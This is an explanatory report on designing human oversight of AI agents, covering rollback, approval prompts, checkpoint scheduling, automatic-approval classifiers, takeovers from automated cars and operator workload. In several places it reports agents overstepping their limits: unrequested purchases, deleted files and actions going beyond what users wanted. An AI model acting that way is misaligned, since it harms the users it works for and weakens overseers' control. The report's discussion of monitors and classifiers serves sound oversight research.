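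Restarting is most dangerous for the payment that received no reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts trying again, which pays the customer twice if the first request went through, with the safer course of treating the payment as unknown until the service provides evidence. Many payment services accept a unique reference with each request and pay only once per reference. But an agent that restarts from an earlier point may write a slightly different request, which the service treats as new. Conventional software should therefore generate the reference from the refund's case number, so that it stays the same.

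The order of an agent's steps can make it safer to stop. Moving files between two drives usually means copying them and then deleting the originals. If the agent copies and checks the whole folder before it deletes anything, at least one complete set of files will exist whenever the operator stops it.

Undoing finished work is harder. The agent's memory and its environment have to be restored to the same point, or its memory may still list files as moved after they have been put back. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both and keeps a record of earlier attempts, so the agent can still use what it learned from them. This works for files and programs the system controls, but it can't recall a sent e-mail or reverse a completed payment.

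For those, the operator needs compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as asking a customer to return money. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) sets out a procedure that logs each completed action, compensates for later actions before the earlier ones they depend on, and then sends the user a report. In the shop, the agent would cancel a replacement coat before reopening the claim that led to it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls rollback the most demanding of its six ways to interrupt an agent, because every tool that changes something outside the agent must also offer a way to compensate for the change. Compensation can also fail, for instance if the customer refuses to return the money.

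Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by delaying when an action becomes permanent. For example, a trash folder that keeps deleted e-mails for 30 days makes a mistaken deletion easy to reverse.

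## When should the system stop and ask for approval?

The operator can use a control whenever she likes, but an agent can also stop by itself and ask her. Each question takes time and interrupts her other work. If there are no questions, she may discover a mistake only after the agent has spent an hour building on it or has done something nobody can undo. Designers use two kinds of stop. At a checkpoint, the agent pauses for the operator to confirm its work so far. A permission prompt asks her to approve or refuse a single action before the agent carries it out.

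### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives an early rule for this trade-off. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut read each e-mail the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Each option had one value if she wanted an appointment and another if she didn't. LookOut weighted the two values by their probabilities and added them to get the option's expected utility, then chose the option with the highest expected utility.

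The refund agent could use the same rule. Suppose it estimates a probability *p* that a claim is valid. Paying an invalid claim loses the shop £80, refusing a valid one loses £20 in goodwill, and asking the overseer takes £2 of her time. If she always answers correctly, the expected costs are:

- pay: £80 × (1 − *p*)
- refuse: £20 × *p*
- ask: £2

Refusing is cheapest when *p* is below 10%, paying is cheapest above 97.5%, and the agent should ask in between. If the overseer is busy with a difficult case and an interruption costs £6, the agent should ask only when *p* is between 30% and 92.5%. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with longer messages before receiving an offer, so LookOut waited longer when the message was longer. When LookOut could not work out the exact date, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user.

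The rule covers one decision at a time. But in a task of 30 steps, an early mistake can spoil every later step, so the value of asking now depends on when the agent will next ask.

### Placing checkpoints in a long task

*When Should Users Check?* extends the calculation to whole tasks. The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks each, such as booking a hotel or filling a shopping cart. Most participants followed the same cycle. They compared the final result with what they expected (confirm), went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error (diagnose), told the agent how to fix it (correct), and waited while the agent repeated the work from that step (redo). Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

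The model looks for the checkpoints that minimise the expected time this cycle takes. If every step takes equally long to check and to redo, its central formula is:

T(*i*, *j*) = C + S(*i*, *j*) × V(*j*) + Σ F(*i*, *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × D + K + (*j* − *m* + 1) × R + V(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i* | Last step the operator has confirmed (0 at the start) |
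| *j* | Step after which the next checkpoint comes |
| *m* | First step that went wrong |
| T(*i*, *j*) | Expected time from step *i* to the end if the next checkpoint is after step *j* |
| V(*j*) | Smallest expected time from step *j* to the end, with the best choice of checkpoints |
| S(*i*, *j*) | Probability that steps *i* + 1 to *j* all succeed |
| F(*i*, *m*) | Probability that step *m* is the first to fail after step *i* |
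| C | Time to confirm the work at a checkpoint |
| D | Time to inspect one step during diagnosis |
| K | Time to tell the agent what to correct |
| R | Time for the agent to redo one step |

The operator always spends C. If every step since the last checkpoint succeeded, only the rest of the task remains. If step *m* failed, she inspects the steps up to *m* and corrects the agent, which redoes steps *m* to *j*. The calculation then resumes from step *m* − 1, the last one known to be right.

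A computer solves this by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the task. V is zero after the final check because nothing remains. The program then finds the best next checkpoint from the second-last position, uses that answer to do the same for the position before it, and so on to the start.

The paper's example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. The agent completes all five without an error only 32% of the time. C, D and R are each one unit of time, and K drops out because the operator has to correct every error whatever the schedule. Working backwards gives V(4) = 1.53, V(3) = 2.39, V(2) = 3.22 and V(1) = 5.48. If the first checkpoint comes after step 2, there are three possibilities:

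- Both steps succeed (probability 0.49), and 3.22 units remain.
- Step 1 fails (0.30). The operator inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the task is back at the start.
- Step 1 succeeds and step 2 fails (0.21). The operator inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and 5.48 units remain.

So V(0) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (3 + V(0)) + 0.21 × (3 + 5.48), which gives V(0) = 7.51. Placing the first checkpoint after step 1, 3, 4 or 5 instead raises this to 7.69, 7.85, 8.42 or 8.89, so the best schedule is to check after step 2 and again after step 5. If step 2 turns out to be wrong, the next checkpoint comes after step 3 instead. (The paper's figure seems to label each starting point by the next step to be run, so its "1" is the start of the task.)

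The same calculation for a more reliable agent shows how much the length of the task matters:

| Task | Chance of no error | Best schedule | Expected time | Checking only at the end | Checking every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five-step example | 32% | After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| 5 steps at 99% each | 95% | At the end | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| 100 steps at 99% each | 37% | About every 10 steps | 22 | 91 | 103 |

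An agent that rarely needs checking on a short task still needs regular checks on a long one. When errors are rare and the steps are alike, the best number of steps between checks is roughly the square root of 2C / [(1 − *p*) × (D + R)], where *p* is now the success rate per step. When C, D and R are equal and the success rate is 99%, this means a check every ten steps. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors needs checks a tenth as often.

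### What the checkpoint study found

The researchers tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and each step succeeded 87.5% to 93% of the time. Each person supervised every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

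The checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

All of the compared runs contained an error. At the study's success rates, about a third of runs would have none, and in those the extra checks would only add time, so the average time saved in practice would probably be smaller. The number of checks may also matter more than their exact placement. In the researchers' simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than checkpoints placed at random with the best frequency. A designer who cannot estimate every probability could space the checks evenly and still get most of the benefit.

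The model assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong, that errors carry over into later steps, and that an operator who confirms a step has established that everything before it is correct. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Participants failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study, and participants in the aquarium task accepted wrong answers after reading the agent's trace. The model also needs a success rate for each step, which developers would have to take from records of past work because agents' own confidence is a poor source.

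The formula accounts only for time. Replacing a wrong item in a shopping cart takes 20 seconds, but a deleted file that had no copy can't be recovered. The agent has to ask before taking an action that can't be undone.

### How well people judge permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people answer such prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

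Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them, regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

The exact figure of 13.6% is unreliable for several reasons. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. They were paid for a coding task and may have assumed that the test environment was safe. Each saw only one planted command among many harmless requests, which is realistic, but it means the study did not measure how people respond after a first scare. Anthropic also chose the commands, and it published the result to explain why it was making its own classifier the default. It does not say whether the dangerous prompt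 appeared at a random point, so testers who saw it late may have differed from the others in ways besides how many prompts they had answered. Even so, correcting these problems would be very unlikely to produce a rate that anyone would accept for a safeguard.

Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. The 3% rate would be correct if the other 97% of requests were harmless, and users may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach. Still, the 39% rate shows that the same users do object when the agent asks about something they have an opinion on.

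People also do better when prompts are few and clearly worded. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Most of those they let through were less serious than a destructive command. For instance, 30 of the 34 people in this group approved an unrequested call to the airport. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68%. The prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal, so participants had good reason to keep reading.

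Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who reviewed each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment ended, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But it seems designers cannot count on users to decide difficult questions in advance.

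### Why people stop reading

Habituation is a weakening response to something that happens repeatedly without consequence. Research on security warnings has found that people pay less attention to them after repeated exposure (cited in Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of permission decisions). Permission prompts have features that encourage habituation. They look alike, they interrupt people who want to get on with something else, and approving them almost always turns out well. When a dangerous request appears in the same box with the same buttons, the operator approves it out of habit.

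Habituation is easy to confuse with two other causes of careless approval: fatigue and a deliberate choice to skip prompts when the risk seems small. A tired operator recovers after a break, but a habituated one may click just as quickly the next morning. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they still looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee said that prompts every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

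Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive. The developers reported their own habits, and the real rates may be higher.

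Even attentive users can't properly assess some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval of everything. In 31, the prompt gave too little information because it showed the command instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

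Careless approval changes Horvitz's calculation. The 2.5% threshold for checking an £80 refund assumes that the overseer notices every wrong payment. If she misses some, the new threshold is 2.5% divided by the share she catches:

| Share of wrong payments she catches | Ask when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% |
| 60% (as in Yan's study) | 4% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 18% |
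| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts) | 50% |

The catch rates come from other tasks, so the thresholds are only illustrative. But they show how a cautious designer can make things worse by adding prompts for unlikely errors. The extra prompts lower the operator's catch rate, which makes every prompt less useful, including the important ones.

### Automatic approval

Many developers now leave most approvals to software. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, the agent may read files and edit those in the current project without review, because these actions change nothing or are easy to reverse. A classifier reviews all other actions, including system commands and connections to websites. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but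 not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. Cursor, a competing coding tool, uses a similar design. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that Cursor interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

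When tested on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, an early version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's request too broadly. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite their history. Asking the user one question about what she meant could have settled this.

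Automatic approval also makes it harder for the operator to know what she has allowed. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. People also disagree about whether a classifier should replace human review altogether. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

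### Approving each action or interrupting the agent

An operator can let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people move towards this approach as they gain experience. It covers Claude Code use from late 2025 to early 2026, before automatic approval by a classifier became the default.

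| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | 9% |

A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but do so differently. This is plausible, since a user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. But the figures also fit other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and users who dislike the agent may have stopped using it before becoming experienced. Interruptions also aren't always safety measures. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

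Interrupting works only if the operator is watching and the damage takes time to develop. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and Summer Yue's messages arrived after her agent had begun deleting e-mail. Approving each action doesn't require quick reactions, but it requires attention that people cannot sustain over hundreds of prompts. The two methods therefore suit different actions. An agent can edit files freely if every earlier version is saved, because an interruption ten minutes later still prevents most of the harm, but it should ask before it sends a payment.

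Asking for approval only before irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, if the agents in the earlier alert example took 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day, the person overseeing them would get about one prompt every six minutes, instead of about 21 a minute if every action needed approval. The estimate comes from a language model that saw each action in isolation. Half the actions were also software work, so a business whose agents send money all day would have a higher share of irreversible actions.

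### Which decisions deserve a person's attention

The agent should ask not only before irreversible actions but also when the operator knows something the agent can't find out, above all what she wants. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. They most often wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when their instructions were ambiguous (57%).

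| Decision | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for a long or unfamiliar task | Ask before starting | The operator knows her own aims, and early errors cost most |
| Ambiguous instruction | Ask when it affects the result | The agent would otherwise have to guess |
| Edit to a file with saved versions | Proceed, and review at the next checkpoint | She can reverse it |
| Large payment, public post or permanent deletion | Ask every time | She cannot reverse it |
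| Sending passwords to an unknown website | Block without asking | No legitimate task needs it, and she might approve it by mistake |

The case for asking for approval is strongest for plans, because users often reject them and can still change them easily. But approving a plan does not authorise every action that follows. For example, an overseer who approves "refund customers whose parcels are missing" has not agreed to pay 400 people because of one faulty courier record.

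Like a good alert, an approval request should describe the action's effect in terms the operator can judge. One request can cover 30 similar payments if it gives the total and lists the unusual cases first. Requests for irreversible actions should look different from routine ones so that the operator doesn't answer them out of habit.

The right number of checkpoints changes as the operator learns how reliable the agent is. *When Should Users Check?* proposes starting with a cautious estimate for each kind of step and updating it after every success or failure. Suppose the shop starts by treating the agent as if it had got nine of ten steps right. With the equal costs used earlier, the shop should check about every three steps. If the next 90 steps are all correct, the estimate rises to 99 out of 100, and a check every ten steps is enough. When the supplier replaces the underlying model, the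 old record no longer applies, and the shop should go back to checking every three steps.

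## How quickly and how well can a person take over?

Researchers have studied takeovers most closely in automated driving. A car at motorway speed cannot wait for a person to respond, whereas an agent that requests approval usually can. At Level 2 of the automation scale defined by the engineering body SAE International, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and has to notice problems herself. At Level 3, she may do something else, but she must take over when the car alerts her to do so.

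### From the request to the first action

A takeover request, usually a sound, a dashboard message or a vibration, tells the driver to take control of the car. The time budget runs from the request until the automation reaches its limit, such as a crashed vehicle in the lane. Takeover time runs from the request until the driver deliberately steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that studies generally count steering as deliberate when the wheel turns by more than two degrees, and braking when the pedal is pressed by more than 10%.

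*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) shows how researchers measure takeovers. Participants sat in a driving simulator and did a memory task while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. The car requested a takeover at a random moment after 30 to 60 seconds, so that participants could not anticipate it. At that point it was seven seconds, or about 194 metres, from a collision site. Each participant went through nine takeovers.

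A driver taking over from an automated car faces the out-of-the-loop problem on a scale of seconds, because her hands return to the wheel before she understands the situation. In simulator tests that gave drivers seven seconds to take over, they looked at the road after about 0.9 seconds on average and touched the wheel after about 1.8. These movements are partly reflexes, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the timing changes little between situations. But a driver holding the wheel may not yet know whether the next lane is free or how fast the car behind is approaching, and she needs to know both before she can choose between braking and changing lanes.

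### What makes drivers slower or faster

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. To isolate single factors, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
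|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound, instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |
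| Request by vibration, instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Holding something delays a driver's takeover much more than looking at a fixed screen does. Another meta-analysis, *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, also found longer takeover times after activities that occupy the hands or block the view of the road. Sound and vibration probably work better than a visual signal as takeover alerts because they reach a driver who is looking elsewhere.

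The size of an alert's benefit is less certain. The 0.58-second reduction in the table is about a fifth of the average takeover time, but *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, puts the reduction at 64.7%. Almost all the studies in the table used simulators, and results can differ in real cars. From 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds.

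Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers' times could be much longer than the averages, and that collisions happen among the outliers. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8% of them would need more than seven seconds and about 1% more than ten.

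### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

The first row of the table shows that drivers reacted more slowly when they had more time to take over. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator five or seven seconds to take over and compared them with manual driving. Drivers with five seconds first acted after 2.10 seconds on average, and those with seven after 2.89. Drivers with less time decided and reacted faster but generally worse, so a short takeover time may only reflect how little time the driver had.

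Takeover quality describes how safely and smoothly the person drives after taking over. A common measure is time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A driver 40 metres behind a slower car and closing at 10 metres per second has four seconds. Braking hard can keep her time to collision high, but then the car behind may hit her. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover quality and no agreed standard, so results are hard to compare across studies.

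The speed and quality of a takeover may also depend on different things. In the simulator study *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness responded sooner, but spare mental capacity had more effect on how well they took over.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car set each time budget by adding a buffer to the takeover time it predicts for that driver. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of the budget is for what the driver does after her first action. If the budget is too long, she may mistake the early request for a false alarm. The car could predict her takeover time from signals such as her gaze, her hands and the traffic. But it must also predict when it will reach its own limits,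 and a sudden failure leaves no time to add a buffer.

Evidence from real roads supports allowing time after the first action. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, who generally took over without being asked. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average.

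This is a good reason to keep collision warnings and emergency braking active after the driver takes control. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because a car that is closing on another keeps closing until the brakes have slowed it enough. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who had fitted their cars with extra equipment, so these drivers may not be typical.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

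*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for approving cars with automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that drives the car within its lane. The amended text allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. As soon as the system issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, the car must switch off any built-in screen that the driver is using for other activities. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop in its lane. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

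Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, and about 99% of the older readers in the earlier estimate would act within that time. The margin is smaller if the driver sees no urgency. In one study of non-critical takeovers, cited by Wang and Zhou, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The minimum risk manoeuvre protects the slowest drivers, though stopping in a motorway lane is also risky.

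The regulation also requires that if a driver merely takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand, the system must confirm that she is attentive before handing over control, for example by checking that she is looking at the road. This rule is sensible, but eye tracking cannot show whether she has understood what she sees.

### A takeover that never happened

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary Honda on a motorway at about 75 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was in BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 mode. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the Ford nor its driver braked or swerved. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. A driver further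 ahead had changed lanes in time to avoid it.

The car warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but it never warned him about the Honda. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station, and in the last five seconds he looked ahead three times, for a total of one second. The monitoring system gave an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count, so it classed him as attentive right up to the impact.

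The NTSB criticised the alert timer, which was a fault in the interface, but the crash also had causes outside the interface. The car's sensing and emergency braking did not respond to the Honda, and Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, to avoid false alarms. The Honda had stopped in a traffic lane for unknown reasons, and its driver had a very high blood alcohol level. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Ford driver's distraction, which came from relying too much on the automation. That is partly an interface problem, since a hands-free mode makes it easier to look away, but the driver also knew how the system worked and its limits.

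The standards of Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, also require a monitor to add up short glances away from the road. It should detect when these total ten seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so such a monitor might well have detected this. A third alert might not have prevented the crash, though, because he had returned to the screen after the first two.

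Eight days later, another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia, killing the drivers of both. The Mach-E's monitor had classed its driver as looking at the road, although she was probably using a phone. In a reconstruction, investigators found that when a driver looked at a phone held on top of the steering wheel, the monitor wrongly classed them as looking through the windscreen.

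### Advice instead of control

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over. When its software is uncertain how to proceed, the car can send a request to a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests what to do while the car keeps control of steering and braking. Waymo, the largest US operator, has described showing assistants a view that combines live pictures from the car's outside cameras with a three-dimensional model of what the car has detected. Assistants can also rewind the video to see what happened before the request.

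The person's response time matters less with this design, as long as the car can wait safely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between a car and an assistant in the US, and 250 milliseconds if the assistant is abroad. If the reply also takes 250 milliseconds, a car going 30 mph travels about 6.7 metres during the round trip, plus however far it goes while the assistant thinks.

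*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven US companies' answers to questions about remote assistance. May Mobility reported average delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says nobody has established a limit on delay for remote advice. Several companies said their cars are often designed to pull over or reach another safe state if the connection fails.

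Companies differ in how much they let remote staff drive a car rather than only advise it. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Some of Waymo's US staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, but the company says they have done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

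All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. However, Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. A car that keeps control can therefore still act on a wrong answer that it cannot check. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). No company disclosed how often its assistants step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on them.

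### Taking over from a software agent

This evidence is only an analogy for software agents, and the times in seconds do not carry over. An operator can often pause an agent and take as long as she needs, unless a deadline is near or jobs are still running elsewhere. But she has more to find out than a driver, who can see most of what she needs through the windscreen. If the agent has worked for two hours, the operator has to learn what it did, why, and what remains, which may take many minutes, mostly spent reading.

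The idea of a time budget is still useful. Suppose the refund agent cannot settle 12 claims that it must pay or refuse by five o'clock. If the overseer needs 20 minutes to understand them and 15 to decide, the agent should ask her by 4:15, which leaves a ten-minute buffer. If it gets stuck after that, it should postpone the payments, which is its equivalent of a minimum risk manoeuvre.

Remote assistance may demand less of the overseer than a full takeover. If the agent lacks one fact or preference, she can supply it and let the agent continue. She should take over when the agent has misunderstood the task or keeps failing at the same step.

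A handover display should help her rebuild the context quickly. The following design combines the driving evidence with what operators miss in agents' traces. It is a proposal that designers would have to test on their own tasks:

| What the display contains | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Why the agent stopped and what it needs | Courier records conflict for 12 claims; pay or refuse each one |
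| Time left, and what happens if she does nothing | 45 minutes; the claims then move to tomorrow |
| The instruction in force, with later changes | Refund missing parcels; since Monday, offer vouchers first |
| State of the work, from independent records | Payment service: 31 paid, 12 held, 1 unknown |
| Jobs still running elsewhere | Two replacement coats are being packed |
| What the agent tried and what failed | Two requests to the courier, no reply |
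| Assumptions nobody has confirmed | Both delivery scans refer to the same parcel |

The first two rows should be visible at once, because she needs them to judge whether she has time to read the rest. If the deadline is close, a sound or vibration should alert her to the request even when she is away from the screen.

During the takeover, the display should also show who has control. In Wang and Zhou's data, drivers began to act before the automation switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. This short overlap may be harmless in a car, but an agent still writing to a file that the operator is editing can overwrite her correction. The software should therefore block the agent's changes before letting the operator make hers.

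Returning control to the agent needs as much care, because its picture of the task is now out of date. A safe procedure could have four steps:

1. The operator marks which cases the agent should resume, and whether her corrections apply only to those cases or to future ones as well.
2. The agent reads the current files, accounts and records again. A log of her clicks, like the one CowPilot keeps, would not include a phone call she made to the courier.
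3. The agent lists what has changed since it stopped and the next action it intends to take.
4. She confirms the list, and the agent completes one case for her to check before it continues with the rest.

Operators could also rehearse takeovers. Drivers in the meta-analysis were one second faster the second time they took over, although some of that gain may have come from knowing what to expect. To rehearse, the shop could stop the refund agent halfway through a copy of last month's claims and ask the overseer to finish them. This would show how long she needs to rebuild the context, which the shop could use to set the agent's deadline for asking.

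## How many AI systems can one person oversee?

If an overseer needs 35 minutes to understand and settle one agent's stuck claims, her other agents get no attention in that time. Roboticists have a simple model of how many machines one person can run at once, a number they call fan-out.

### The fan-out model

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), build the model from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it working acceptably again. Fan-out (FO) is then:

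FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose each agent works well for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. While the first agent runs, the operator has time to serve four others, so she can manage 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 agents. Put another way, each agent takes three of every 15 minutes, or 20% of her time.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) counts the time machines spend waiting for the operator as part of the interaction time. If waiting and regaining context add two minutes to each interaction, fan-out drops to 12 / 5 + 1 = 3.4, so she can manage only three agents.

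The basic formula assumes that the agents are alike and independent, that their requests are evenly spaced, and that the operator notices each one immediately. It also assumes that she can be busy every minute, as she would be with five agents, but Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

Uneven timing alone makes a large difference. In the next table, the averages are still 12 and three minutes, but both times vary randomly, following the exponential distribution common in queueing theory.

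| Agents | Operator busy | Average wait per request | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 min | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 min | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 min | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 9.8 min | 3.9 |

With five agents, an average of one is waiting at any moment. Adding more mostly lengthens the queue, because an operator who restarts one agent every three minutes can never keep more than four running on average. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* nevertheless found that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the fan-out. Someone might want a larger team because eight agents get more done than five, as the table shows. With eight, though, each request waits almost ten minutes, which may be harmless for a robot surveying a field but could make another agent miss a payment deadline.

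### Results with robots and uncrewed aircraft

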